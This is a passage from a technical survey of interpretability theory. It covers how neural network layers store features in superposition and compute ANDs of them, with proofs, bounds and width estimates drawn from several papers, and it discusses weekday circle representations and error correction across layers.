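Their two neurons only hold the two readings, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The readout they give for the AND, $h_1+h_2-\tfrac34$, is off by about ¾ when both features are absent. Using $(h_1+h_2)/2-\tfrac14$ instead reduces the error to at most $\tfrac14+\varepsilon$. But the best linear readout without any layer in between also has an error of ¼, so these neurons haven't computed anything new.

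They add that a wider layer can keep the error at $\varepsilon$, but leave the construction to the reader. The three neurons above provide one when applied to the readings $r_1$ and $r_2$ instead of the coordinates. If both features are present, both readings are within $\varepsilon$ of 1, and so is the smaller one. Otherwise the smaller reading belongs to an absent feature and is within $\varepsilon$ of 0. The minimum is therefore a readout of the AND with the same $\varepsilon$, and the maximum is a readout of the OR with the same $\varepsilon$, for any $\varepsilon$ below ½.

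With a wider margin the layer can even remove the error. Let $s=r_1+r_2$. If $\varepsilon<\tfrac14$, then $s$ is above $2-2\varepsilon$ when both features are present and below $1+2\varepsilon$ otherwise, and these ranges don't overlap. Two neurons form a ramp between them,

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1-2\varepsilon)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2+2\varepsilon)}{1-4\varepsilon},$$

which is exactly 1 when both features are present and exactly 0 otherwise. The slope of the ramp is about 1.7 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ but 25 for $\varepsilon=0.24$, so the cost of a thin margin shows up here too. (Both constructions spend neurons on one AND at a time. Sharing neurons among many ANDs takes a different construction, which relies on the same definition.)

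One problem with the third definition is that it allows large negative readings. A neuron that should count how many of three features are active can receive readings of 1, 1 and −3, which add up to −1 instead of 2. Passing each reading through its own ReLU first would fix this, but that takes one neuron per feature and delays the counting by a layer.

Second, the average error can be low even when the readouts fail on the cases that matter for composition. Suppose two features each occur in 1% of texts, independently of each other, and the readouts are perfect except that they miss both features when the two occur together. That happens in one text out of 10,000, so each feature's average error is only 0.0001. Yet the AND of the two features is wrong every time it should be true. An average guarantee can still support composition, but we have to check it separately on the texts where each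 composed feature occurs. The same is true of guarantees that allow rare failures.

So a definition meant for more than one layer needs a fixed margin, and both the inputs and the outputs of a layer have to meet it. The outputs can't satisfy the exact equation $f=Az$, because when the layer above writes its result along a new direction $a'$, it writes $\min(r_1,r_2)\,a'$, which is the AND times $a'$ plus an error of up to $\varepsilon$ times $a'$. A workable version is $f=Az+e$, where the error vector $e$ has a small inner product with every probe. The second definition already allows for this error because it constrains only the readings. Hänni and colleagues describe their choice of definition as open to revision and note that real features may take more than two values.

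### Weekdays on a circle

Some features may need more than one number to describe them. A language model's activations for the names of the seven days of the week differ mainly within a plane, where they form a circle in calendar order. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the model treats such a circle as one two-dimensional feature.

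They define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to each input in some subset of inputs, on which the feature is active. A feature is reducible if a rotation and a shift can split its coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that meet one of two conditions:

- The groups are independent, so $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude are their example.
- The distribution is a mixture of parts that don't overlap, at least one of which has fewer dimensions. Their example is the breed of a dog, with one coordinate per breed and only one of them nonzero at a time.

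A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either. Points spread evenly around a circle are an example. Their coordinates $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ are uncorrelated but not independent, since the sine must be 0 when the cosine is 1, and rotating the circle doesn't change this. Real activations never fit the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely they fit.

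They also tested whether models use the circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B correctly answered about 60% of questions like "Two days from Monday is". The experimenters then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation.

Whether the circle is one feature or several makes little difference to storage. Linear access doesn't require features to be independent, so $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ can be two features with values between −1 and 1, and a weekday then counts as two active features instead of one. The distinction matters for computation because it concerns what the next layer uses as a unit. The definition of irreducibility can't settle that because it describes the statistics of the activations, not what later layers do with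 them, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge.

A circle can also form from yes/no features. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, recorded which of 10,000 words appeared in each stretch of Wikipedia text, and trained a small network to compress these records into 1,000 dimensions and restore them. Every feature was one-dimensional by construction, yet the vectors for the twelve months formed a circle. Some of the interference between related words is useful. A text that contains "December" often contains "Christmas", so what "December" adds to the reading for "Christmas" is usually right.

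The circle also depended on how much the network had to compress the features. In a smaller experiment with twelve features, each correlated with its neighbors in a ring, Prieto and colleagues found a circle when the network had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, the network arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with twelve it made them perpendicular.

Months can form a circle without occurring together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) describes word vectors computed from co-occurrence counts after deleting every co-occurrence between two months. The months still formed a circle when the vocabulary included strongly seasonal words, but not when number words replaced them. These experiments show how a circle can arise from one-dimensional features, but not that it arose that way in Mistral.

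In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested more directly whether the points between the days have any meaning in the model. They fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B and moved an early layer's activation along it at constant speed. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. A late layer's sensitivity to small changes in the early layer had seven minima, one at each weekday.

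Engels and colleagues reported that "very early on Monday" lies slightly toward Sunday on the circle, which would make the angle a continuous measure of time. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighboring days are 44° to 60° apart. Adding "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount. When they moved the activation for "Wednesday" halfway to the next day, the model's predicted hour for a train's departure barely changed. The evidence therefore favors seven separate states for weekdays. Quantities such as numbers may be different, so a theorem might have to cover both discrete and continuous representations.

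If the angle is the unit, each feature value $z_i$ becomes a short vector, each probe becomes a matrix $B_i$, and access means $\lVert B_i^\top f-z_i\rVert<\varepsilon$. Adding a fixed number of days is a rotation, which is linear. But if the number of days is itself an angle $\beta$ stored in the activations, the layer has to compute

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

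These are products of feature values, which a ReLU layer can only approximate. The theorem would therefore have to cover continuous functions, not just ANDs, with more neurons needed for more accuracy.

If there are seven yes/no features instead, ANDs are the right operation. The layer needs 49 of them, one for each combination of a day of the week and a duration from one to seven days, and seven of these lead to each answer. The difficulty is now the small margin for error. Suppose the seven representation vectors have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular heptagon, and the model stores nothing about the day outside that plane. The best linear probe for "Monday" then has an error of 0.40 even with no other features, because the vectors for Sunday and Tuesday are so close to Monday's. (For twelve months the error is 0.47.) The minimum still works when the error is below ½, but this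 leaves a margin of only 0.10 for interference from all the other features.

The theorem must also rule out inputs with two weekdays active at one position. In the heptagon, the vectors for Monday and Wednesday add up to 1.25 times the vector for Tuesday. No guarantee can hold here for every set of $k$ active features, so the theorem needs an assumption about which combinations can occur.

### When the features are unique

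So far we have assumed that the features are known. In a trained model we have to find them, and the same activations might be both a sum $Az$ of one set of features and a sum $Bu$ of another. A claim that a layer combines features 1 and 2 then depends on which description we chose. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that under certain assumptions only one description is efficient, and they call its features atomic.

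Their theorem assumes that $f(x)=Az(x)$ holds exactly for every input, where $z$ has no negative values and at most $k$ nonzero ones. The columns of $A$ have length 1, and some fixed $\gamma>0$ satisfies

$$\lVert Av\rVert_2\ge\gamma\lVert v\rVert_2\quad\text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2k \text{ nonzero entries.}$$

This condition guarantees that the activations determine $z$, though recovering $z$ may require a nonlinear decoder. The last assumption, richness, is that for any choice of $k$ features, no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the values produced by inputs that activate only those features.

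Now take any other description $f=Bu$ that meets the same conditions on $B$ and $u$, with $m'$ features of which at most $k'$ are active. The theorem says that it is the same as the first, up to the order of the features, if any of the following holds:

- $m'=m$ and $k'=k$;
- $k'<k$;
- $m'<m$ and $k'<2k$.

So no description uses fewer active features, and any description with fewer features in total must sometimes have at least twice as many active.

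The case $m'=m$ and $k'=k=2$ shows why. Richness implies that two columns of $B$ must span the same plane as $a_1$ and $a_2$, since finitely many other planes and lines couldn't cover it. The same is true for the plane spanned by $a_1$ and $a_3$. These two planes meet only in the line along $a_1$, so the two pairs of columns of $B$ that span them must share a column, and that column is $a_1$. The argument for smaller dictionaries is harder and uses Hall's marriage theorem, a result about matching two groups.

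Richness is a demanding assumption because it requires every combination of $k$ features to occur, including Monday with Tuesday. It also fails for yes/no features whenever $k\ge2$. For example, two features of value 0 or 1 can only take the values $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, which all lie on three lines through the origin. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the features for which Hänni and colleagues prove their results.

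For those features, uniqueness can fail. Suppose a layer stores "Michael" and "Jordan" along perpendicular directions $a_1$ and $a_2$, so that the activation is $a_1+a_2$ when both words are present. The same activations can be described with three features that never occur together: "only Michael", "only Jordan" and "both", with the third stored along $a_1+a_2$. This description has one more feature, but at most one is active at a time instead of two. A neuron that detects "Michael Jordan" computes a new feature under the first description but copies an existing one under the second.

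Requiring linear access rules out the second description when $\varepsilon < ¼$, because no linear readout of this layer can give the value of "both" with an error below ¼. The first description has no error, so it remains, but this doesn't prove uniqueness for yes/no features in general.

Hierarchies cause a milder ambiguity. If "dog" is active only when "pet" is, then for any $\lambda\ge0$

$$z_{\text{pet}}a_{\text{pet}}+z_{\text{dog}}a_{\text{dog}}=(z_{\text{pet}}+\lambda z_{\text{dog}})\,a_{\text{pet}}+z_{\text{dog}}\,(a_{\text{dog}}-\lambda a_{\text{pet}}).$$

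Both sides have the same features active on the same texts, but they differ in the vector for "dog" and the value of "pet". We can still say which features a layer combines, but not the exact directions along which it combines them. Any calculation of interference depends on those directions.

Peng and colleagues tested a consequence of their theory that doesn't require knowing the atoms. Under further assumptions about the training data, they prove that larger sparse autoencoders should recover more of the atomic features, starting with the most common, so features in a small autoencoder should reappear in larger ones. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature autoencoders had a close match in every larger one. Between autoencoders trained on different data, 26% to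 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. This is evidence that the features are stable, not that they give a unique description. They suggest testing residual streams next.

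## What one feed-forward layer can compute from shared neurons

The straightforward way to compute the AND of every pair of $m$ yes/no features is to give each pair its own neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i+z_j-1)$. That takes $m(m-1)/2$ neurons, or about 500,000 for a thousand features, and nearly all of them output zero on any given text. If five features are active, for example, they form ten pairs, so only ten neurons have a nonzero output.

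Hänni and colleagues use the term "universal AND" for the task of making all these ANDs linearly readable at once. They show that a layer can do this with far fewer neurons if each neuron helps compute the ANDs of many pairs.

### Letting pairs share neurons

Suppose for now that every feature has its own coordinate in the layer's input, so the inputs don't interfere. Each neuron gets a random subset of the features, which includes any given feature with probability $p$. The neuron adds up the values of the features in its subset, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. Its output is 0 if at most one feature in the subset is active, and otherwise the number of active features minus 1. To read "$i$ and $j$", we average the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both $i$ and $j$. An average is a weighted sum, so this is a linear probe.

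Take three neurons with the subsets {1,2,4}, {1,2,5} and {1,2,6}, and average them to read "1 and 2":

| Active features | Neuron {1,2,4} | Neuron {1,2,5} | Neuron {1,2,6} | Reading | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4/3 | 1 |
| 1, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Feature 5 belongs to one of the three neurons, so it adds a third to the reading whenever feature 1 or 2 is also active. In the last row, every neuron contains a stray active feature, and the reading is the same as when features 1 and 2 are both active.

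Using three neurons for an AND that one neuron could compute is worthwhile because many pairs share each neuron. The neuron {1,2,5} is also used for the pairs "1 and 5" and "2 and 5", and a neuron with 1,000 features in its subset is used for 499,500 pairs. In a layer with $d$ neurons, an average of $p^2d$ contain any given pair, regardless of the number of features $m$. If $d=10{,}000$ and $p=0.05$, each pair has about 25 neurons, whether there are a thousand features or a million.

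Another active feature belongs to about a fraction $p$ of a pair's neurons. The typical errors follow from this:

- If one feature of the pair is active along with $k-1$ others, the reading should be 0 and is about $(k-1)p$.
- If both are active along with $k-2$ others, the reading should be 1 and is about $1+(k-2)p$.
- If neither is active, a neuron responds only when its subset contains two strays, so the reading is about $k(k-1)p^2/2$, which is smaller.

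So the error shrinks when fewer features are active and when the subsets are smaller. But smaller subsets also leave each pair with fewer neurons, and an average over only a few neurons is unreliable, as the table shows. To halve $p$ and keep $p^2d$ the same, the layer needs four times as many neurons.

### How many neurons are enough

Hänni and colleagues prove that for any fixed $k$ and a large enough $m$, one layer of

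$$d=\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)$$

neurons makes every pairwise AND readable to within $\varepsilon$. The tilde hides powers of $\log m$. Their proof sketch sets $p=\log^2 m/\sqrt d$, which gives each pair about $\log^4 m$ neurons, and arrives at $d$ of order $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$.

Powers of a logarithm can be large. Shi and colleagues point out that $\log_2^8 m$ is about 25 billion for a million features. Taken literally, the formula would require five times as many neurons as there are pairs at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

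A direct count is much more favorable. The errors in a reading add up feature by feature, so every reading is within $\varepsilon$ on every allowed input if no feature belongs to a fraction $\varepsilon/(k-1)$ or more of any other pair's neurons. There are about $m^3/2$ ways to choose a pair and a third feature. A Chernoff bound, which limits how far a random count strays from its mean, shows how large $d$ must be for all of these combinations to pass at once. For $k=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, with subsets that each contain about 5% of the features, a random draw succeeds at least 99% of the time at these widths:

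| Features | Pairs | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500 billion | 433,000 |
| 1 billion | 500 quadrillion | 630,000 |

In the first row the layer has fewer neurons than input features, and each pair's AND is spread over about 1,200 of them.

Errors of up to ½ are still small enough for the layer to count as computing something, because stray features only raise readings. Every error is therefore at least 0 and below ½, and subtracting slightly less than ¼ from every reading brings all the errors below ¼ in size. No linear readout of the inputs can achieve this, since even the best one has errors as large as ¼.

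The count also shows that when $\varepsilon/k$ is small, $d$ grows with the cube of $k/\varepsilon$ and not just its square, which the tilde hides. This is because each pair needs more neurons to guarantee that no third feature belongs to too many of those neurons. With 32 active features instead of five, a million features take about 212 million neurons. Most of these are needed only to cover the worst case. If the layer only has to read all the ANDs correctly for one fixed set of 32 active features, in 99% of random draws, about 3.5 million neurons are enough.

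A probe that reads both these neurons and the original features, which are still in the residual stream, can compute any yes/no function of two features. For example, "Michael or Jordan" is $z_1+z_2$ minus the AND, "exactly one of the two" is $z_1+z_2$ minus twice the AND, and "Michael without Jordan" is $z_1$ minus the AND. Hänni and colleagues extend the construction to ANDs of $n$ features by changing the bias to $-(n-1)$. Since any yes/no function of a few features is a weighted sum of such ANDs, one layer can in principle make all of them readable. The number of neurons needed rises quickly with $n$, because only $p^nd$ neurons contain a given group of $n$ features. With 5% subsets, the layer needs about 20 times as many neurons to give each triple as many as each pair would get.

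### Inputs that already overlap

In a language model the features arrive as the overlapping sum $f=Az$, not on separate coordinates. Hänni and colleagues adapt the construction by replacing each feature with its probe, so that a neuron's input weights are the sum of the probe vectors for its subset. Their theorem for this case says that a width of

$$d=\tilde O(\sqrt m/\varepsilon^2)$$

is enough for fixed $k$.

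The paper's abstract gives a different rate, $\tilde O(m^{2/3})$, for apparently the same task. The body of the paper gives that rate for deep networks that imitate a whole circuit of logical operations and correct errors between layers. A rough estimate suggests that $m^{2/3}$ is also the right rate for the one-layer construction with ordinary random directions. A neuron adds up about $pm$ readings, each with interference of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. If the signs are random, the total interference is about $\sqrt{pmk/d}$. The construction needs $p$ around $1/\sqrt d$, so this total stays small only if $d^{3/2}$ is well above $km$, which for fixed $k$ means a width above $m^{2/3}$.

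Both rates come from reading the features one by one and then adding up the readings. A layer can skip that step and beat both rates if the features lie along suitable directions. Let the representation vector of feature $i$ have a 1 for each neuron whose subset should contain the feature and a 0 elsewhere. The activation vector $Az$ then already consists of the sums that the neurons need, so the layer only has to subtract 1 and apply the ReLU. Each original feature also remains linearly accessible, by averaging over the coordinates where its vector has a 1. The width is the same as for separate inputs, 433,000 for a million features in the example above, and it grows only with $\log m$.

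Hänni and colleagues state a corollary in the same spirit. If $m$ is any fixed power of $d$, there are directions and weights for which a layer of width $d$ makes all pairwise ANDs readable with an error of $\tilde O(1/\sqrt d)$. (They also prove a version for layers with random weights, which bears on what training can find.)

### Reading an AND directly from the stored vector

The universal AND turns one activation vector into another from which the ANDs can be read. Single neurons can also detect ANDs directly in the stored vector if it is wide enough. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show how wide it must be for random Gaussian directions and random sets of $k$ active features. Each AND has its own neuron, which adds the readings of its two features and compares the sum with a cutoff. Without interference the sum would be 0, 1 or 2. With interference, a cutoff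 slightly above 3/2 works better than 3/2 itself, because many more pairs have one active feature than have two, and each pair with one could cause a false alarm.

When $m=k^4$, getting all the original features right with high probability requires a width whose leading term is $18k\ln k$. For all the pairwise ANDs, the leading term is $50k\ln k$ with the best cutoff and $72k\ln k$ with a cutoff of 3/2. With 32 active features out of about a million, that is roughly 2,000 dimensions for the features and 5,500 for the ANDs with the best cutoff. These two widths agree to leading order when $m$ grows faster than any power of $k$. Guaranteeing correct results for every input again requires a much larger width, on the order of $k^2\log m$.

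Li and colleagues also show that the form of the guarantee matters more for ANDs than for single features. If interference makes one inactive feature look strongly present, its ANDs with all the active features can fail together. These failures are rare but can account for most of the average number of errors. In an extreme simulated case, none of the 4,096 sampled networks made an error, although the exact average was $2.8\times10^{19}$ errors per network.

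This scheme uses one neuron per AND, so it saves no neurons. But it shows that a vector wide enough to store the features needs to be at most a small factor wider to store their ANDs.

### Why choosing the outputs costs more

The random subsets in the universal AND don't depend on which ANDs are useful to the model. A language model has to connect "Michael Jordan" to basketball and "Michael Phelps" to swimming, but most of the 500 billion pairs aren't useful. It has to compute particular ANDs and write each one along a particular direction.

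Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, work out what this costs. They consider one fixed architecture and a numbered list of $m'$ pairs of features. Setting the parameters must make output 1 the AND of the first pair, output 2 the AND of the second, and so on, and the architecture must be able to handle any such list. They prove that the parameters then need

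$$\Omega(m'\log m')\ \text{bits}.$$

The proof works by counting functions. A fixed set of pairs can be ordered in $m'!$ ways. Each ordering gives a different function, so each needs a different setting of the parameters. Distinguishing $m'!$ settings takes $\log_2(m'!)$ bits, or about $m'\log_2m'-1.44m'$. For a million ANDs, this is 18.5 million bits.

Real networks make mistakes, but Adler and Shavit show that allowing mistakes doesn't greatly reduce the number of bits the parameters must contain. They imagine a sender who encodes a message as an ordering of the list of pairs and transmits only the network's parameters. The receiver runs the network on $m'$ test inputs, each of which activates just the two features of one pair on the list. That pair's AND is the only true one, so the output that responds reveals the pair's place in the ordering. The receiver recovers the message from the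 places of all the pairs, so the parameters must contain at least as many bits as the message.

Now suppose the network is wrong on a fraction $\delta<\tfrac12$ of the test inputs. The sender uses only orderings that differ from each other on more than a fraction $2\delta$ of the inputs, and the receiver picks the one closest to the network's outputs. At least $((1-2\delta)m')!$ such orderings exist, so the requirement is still of order $m'\log m'$. The choice of test inputs matters because most pairs of features aren't on the list, so a network that always output "no" would usually be right on a random pair of active features.

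To turn bits into neurons, Adler and Shavit assume a fixed number of $d\times d$ weight matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight. The network then has on the order of $d^2$ bits, so

$$d=\Omega\big(\sqrt{m'\log m'}\big),\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad m'=O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\log d}\right).$$

Storing $m'$ features takes only $O(\log m')$ dimensions for fixed $k$ and $\varepsilon$, so the gap between storing and computing is exponential.

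The size of the gap in practice depends on $m'$. A feed-forward layer with $4d$ neurons has $8d^2$ weights, or $64d^2$ bits at 8 bits per weight. The table compares the width at which such a layer has enough bits with the width sufficient to store the outputs when at most five are active and the error must be below one half.

| Chosen ANDs | Bits to specify their order | Width enough to store them | Width below which one layer has too few bits |
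|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18.5 million | 6,450 | 540 |
| 1 billion | 28.5 billion | 9,210 | 21,100 |
| 1 trillion | 38.4 trillion | 11,970 | 775,000 |

For a million ANDs, the counting bound doesn't raise the required width, because any layer wide enough for this storage scheme already has more bits than the bound requires. The counting bound becomes the stricter requirement somewhere in the hundreds of millions of ANDs. Between a billion and a trillion ANDs, the width needed for computing grows about 37-fold, while the width needed for storing grows by only 30%.

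The bound concerns what an architecture can be set to do, and a single function can be much cheaper. If the pairs on the list follow a simple rule, a short description of the rule is enough. The order of the outputs isn't essential, however. Adler and Shavit also count the ways to choose the pairs when their order doesn't matter, which takes at least

$$m'\log_2\frac{m(m-1)/2}{m'}\ \text{bits}$$

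if the network makes no errors. Choosing a million pairs from a million features takes at least 18.9 million bits by this count, about as many as ordering them. But when the list contains every pair, the formula gives zero, because there is nothing left to choose.

### A network that nearly meets the bound

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes any such list with $O(\sqrt{m'}\log m')$ neurons and a fixed number of layers, which is within a factor of $\sqrt{\log m'}$ of their lower bound. Its outputs are exact, provided that at most two input features are active.

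This network gives each output its own random set of around $\log m'$ neurons, called an output channel, whereas the universal AND gives each input feature a random set and relies on the overlaps. The first matrix reads each input feature from the stored vector and writes it to the channels of all the ANDs that use it. For example, it writes "Michael" to the channels for "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Phelps", but "Jordan" only to the first of these. With a bias of −1, the neurons in a channel output 1 if both of its features are active and 0 if only one is. The second matrix averages over each channel and writes the result along a new random direction, and further ReLUs round away the remaining noise. Reading and writing are both linear, so they can be combined in advance into one $d\times d$ matrix, and no layer needs $m'$ neurons.

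Output channels fail for features that appear in too many ANDs. A feature used in $t$ ANDs writes to about $t\log m'$ neurons out of roughly $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$, so two such features overlap by chance in about $t^2\log m'/\sqrt{m'}$ neurons. At $t=m'^{1/4}$ this accidental overlap is as large as a genuine channel. From this point, Adler and Shavit handle ANDs of two heavily used features by going back to random sets of neurons for the inputs, as in the universal AND. This works because there can't be many heavily used features, so their sets can be larger. ANDs of one heavily used and one lightly used feature need a third method.

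The main weakness is that the width grows exponentially with the number of active features. Allowing $k$ of them multiplies the width by a factor of order $k2^k\log m$. Without the logarithm, this factor is 160 for $k=5$ and about 137 billion for $k=32$. The universal AND depends far less strongly on $k$.

### Why the two results don't conflict

For all pairs of a million features, $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ is about 3.7 million. The universal AND needed only 433,000 neurons, and the difference grows with $m$. Adler and Shavit note that an early version of the universal AND beats their bound and that it keeps inputs and outputs out of superposition. That can't fully explain the result, because they also say the bound on parameter bits holds whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition.

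Shi and colleagues note that the tasks differ and that the readouts must be counted. The universal AND is a single function, so its weights don't have to encode any choice. Reading out "Michael Jordan" requires knowing which neurons to average, and that information is in the probe, outside the layer. A full set of probes for 500 billion pairs contains far more numbers than the layer. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies the same task, also limits the number of neurons but allows many parameters.

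We can add a second matrix to the universal AND construction to output only selected ANDs. This matrix reads $m'$ ANDs from the shared neurons and writes each along a new random direction. Each reading has an error of about $1/\sqrt d$, and a fraction of about $1/\sqrt d$ of that error leaks into any other output. If the errors have random signs, $m'$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{m'}/d$, which is small only while $m'$ is well below $d^2$. This heuristic argument gives the same limit as counting bits, up to logarithmic factors. Hänni and colleagues also estimate informally that a layer can both store and compute with $\tilde O(d^2)$ features.

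### How much of the reading gap this closes

Garg and colleagues observed that a layer with $d_2$ neurons amounts to only $d_2$ linear probes of the layer before it. The universal AND shows that such a layer can still compute more than $d_2$ new features. Each neuron receives a mixture that corresponds to no single feature, and after the ReLU, far more ANDs are linearly accessible than there are neurons.

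The next layer could read any of those ANDs, just as this layer could read any of the original features, but it too has a limited number of neurons. The gap closes only for ANDs that the layer selects and writes out for later use, and the number of parameters limits how many of these there can be. At $d=10{,}000$, a layer with 40,000 neurons and 8-bit weights has 6.4 billion bits, enough to specify the order of at most about 240 million ANDs. That is 6,000 per neuron, so each neuron could be shared among many ANDs before the layer reached this limit, although no known construction comes close to it when dozens of features are active.

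It is also far below what the layer could store. Specifying the billion features that fit into 9,210 dimensions as an arbitrary list of ANDs would take 28.5 billion bits, and the weights of a feed-forward layer of that width hold 5.4 billion bits. Producing all the features would therefore take at least six layers, unless the list is regular enough to have a shorter description.

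## Keeping errors from growing over many layers

A layer that adds two readings to compute an AND can double their error. If the error doubles at every such layer, an error of 0.01 reaches 0.32 after five layers and 0.64 after six, which is too large to tell a present feature from an absent one.

Taking the minimum of two readings keeps the error from doubling, but the error still grows because each layer also writes its results along overlapping directions, which adds new interference. If every layer adds 0.02, the total error reaches 0.5 after 25 layers. A deep computation therefore needs a step that removes errors.

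### Correcting one feature

For a single yes/no feature with reading $x$, two neurons are enough:

$$c(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-\tfrac12)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-\tfrac32).$$

If $x$ is below ¼, both neurons are zero and so is the result. If $x$ is above ¾, both are on and the result, their difference, is exactly 1. In between, the result is $2x-\tfrac12$, which is twice as far from ½ as $x$ was. Repeated corrections therefore repair any error below ½. For example, a reading of 0.6 becomes 0.7, then 0.9, then 1. One correction after every AND is enough if its input readings are within ⅛ of the correct values.

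The hand-built network in *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) uses this pair of neurons to keep a yes/no value intact over several layers. A single neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ would return everything below ½ to zero, but it would also turn 1.01 into 1.02, and then into 1.04 at the next layer. The second neuron makes the function flat near 1 as well.

Correcting every feature takes too many neurons. A layer with a million features would need two million, and it can't use fewer by correcting only the active features, because different features are active in different texts.

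### Correcting all the features at once

Hänni and colleagues avoid this problem by rounding sums of features instead of individual features. For example, with a width of $d=10{,}000$ and at most $k=4$ active features, their correction layer works as follows.

1. Each feature gets a new representation vector, which is zero except on a random set of about $\sqrt{d/k}$ coordinates (here 50), where it is $+1$ or $-1$ at random.
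2. The layer reads every feature with its old probe and writes the reading along the new vector. Both operations are linear, so one $d\times d$ matrix performs them together, and the layer never needs a neuron for each feature.
3. With perfect readings, every coordinate would now hold a whole number, usually 0, because only active features contribute. Errors in the readings shift it a little. A staircase function made of eight ReLUs rounds each coordinate to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, which works if the shift is less than ⅓.
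4. A later layer reads a feature by averaging over its 50 coordinates, with the signs taken into account.

The rounding removes the old errors, but the new vectors also overlap, which creates new ones. In the example, a feature shares about one of its 50 coordinates with the active features, so its reading is off by about 0.02. In general, the new error is about $\sqrt{k/d}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $k$ is the number of active features and $d$ is the width. It does not depend on the size of the old error.

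The size of the sets is a compromise. With smaller sets, a single shared coordinate would distort the reading more. Larger sets would make each coordinate add up the readings of more features, and their errors might shift the coordinate by more than ⅓.

This second danger limits the number of features. Each coordinate adds up about $m/\sqrt{dk}$ readings. Because the signs are random, their errors mostly cancel, and the total shift is about

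$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sqrt{dk}}}.$$

For fixed $k$, the readings arrive with errors of about $1/\sqrt d$, so the shift stays small only while $m$ is well below $d^{1.5}$.

With 10,000 features in the example, each coordinate sums 50 readings, each off by about 0.02. The typical shift is therefore 0.14, and all but about 2% of the coordinates round correctly. With 100,000 features the typical shift is 0.45, and the rounding fails. So at a width of 10,000, this layer corrects about as many features as it has coordinates. If the typical shift is held at 0.14, the number of features it can correct per coordinate grows with the width $d$ as $\sqrt d/100$, which reaches ten at a width of one million. Each coordinate uses eight neurons, so by this rough estimate the method needs fewer neurons than separate correctors only above a width of about 160,000. Errors from a preceding AND layer are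 larger than 0.02, which raises that figure.

### Emulating a deep circuit

By alternating AND layers with correction layers, Hänni and colleagues arrive at a theorem about Boolean circuits. These consist of levels of gates, each of which computes a yes/no function of at most two values from the level before. Every such function is a weighted sum of a constant, its inputs and their AND, so AND layers are sufficient. For a circuit with $m$ values at each level and $L$ levels, they state that a network with

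$$\text{width } d=\tilde O(m^{2/3}k^2)\quad\text{and depth } 2L$$

makes the circuit's outputs linearly readable to within $\varepsilon$. Equivalently, for fixed $k$, a network of width $d$ can emulate circuits of width about $d^{1.5}$, at the price of twice the depth. The depth $L$ can be as large as any fixed power of $m$.

The theorem requires that at most $k$ values be true at the input and at every later level of the circuit. This rules out runaway conjunctions and also most plain negations. A gate that computes "not Michael" is true on almost every text, so a sparse circuit can include few gates like it, though it can include "Jordan without Michael". The width also has a factor of $k^2$, so it is about 40 times larger for 32 active features than for five.

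The guarantee excludes a negligible share of the inputs, one that shrinks faster than any power of $1/m$ as $m$ grows. For fixed $k$, a lemma in the appendix shows how to remove these exceptions. There are fewer than $m^k$ ways to choose exactly $k$ active features, so if random weights fail on each input with negligible probability, some choice of weights works on all of them. This result also concerns large $m$ and gives no failure rate for a network of a particular size.

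Hänni and colleagues only sketch the proof of the depth theorem. The appendix has a longer argument for the correction layer, but parts of the appendix are still working notes, with reminders to check a bound. The derivation of $d^{1.5}$ above suggests that the exponent is right for this method, but it doesn't provide the missing constants.

If a trained network corrects errors this way, small disturbances of its activations should hardly change its output. In experiments from 2023, Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus of this kind around the activations of GPT-2 small. Hänni and colleagues call these plateaus weak evidence for error correction.

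### Leaving no error at all

Adler and Shavit round the outputs of their AND network until they are exact. The outputs then have the same form as the inputs and carry no error that could accumulate, so any number of copies of the network can be stacked. Each copy takes a fixed number of layers.

For $m$ outputs, their width is $O(\sqrt m\log m)$, and they describe the rate $m^{2/3}$ as easier to attain. These rates compare only how fast the widths grow. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, $\sqrt m\log m$ is about 20,000 for a million outputs, whereas $m^{2/3}$ is 10,000. The first becomes smaller at around 600 million outputs. The $m^{2/3}$ result also hides logarithmic factors that nobody has worked out.

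The basic version allows only two active inputs, which limits chaining. Two active features form only one pair, so at most one AND is true, and the next layer of ANDs has nothing to combine it with. A useful chain has to carry older features along or allow more active features. Adler and Shavit cover larger $k$, but their width then includes a factor of $2^k$.

### Packing small networks into a large one

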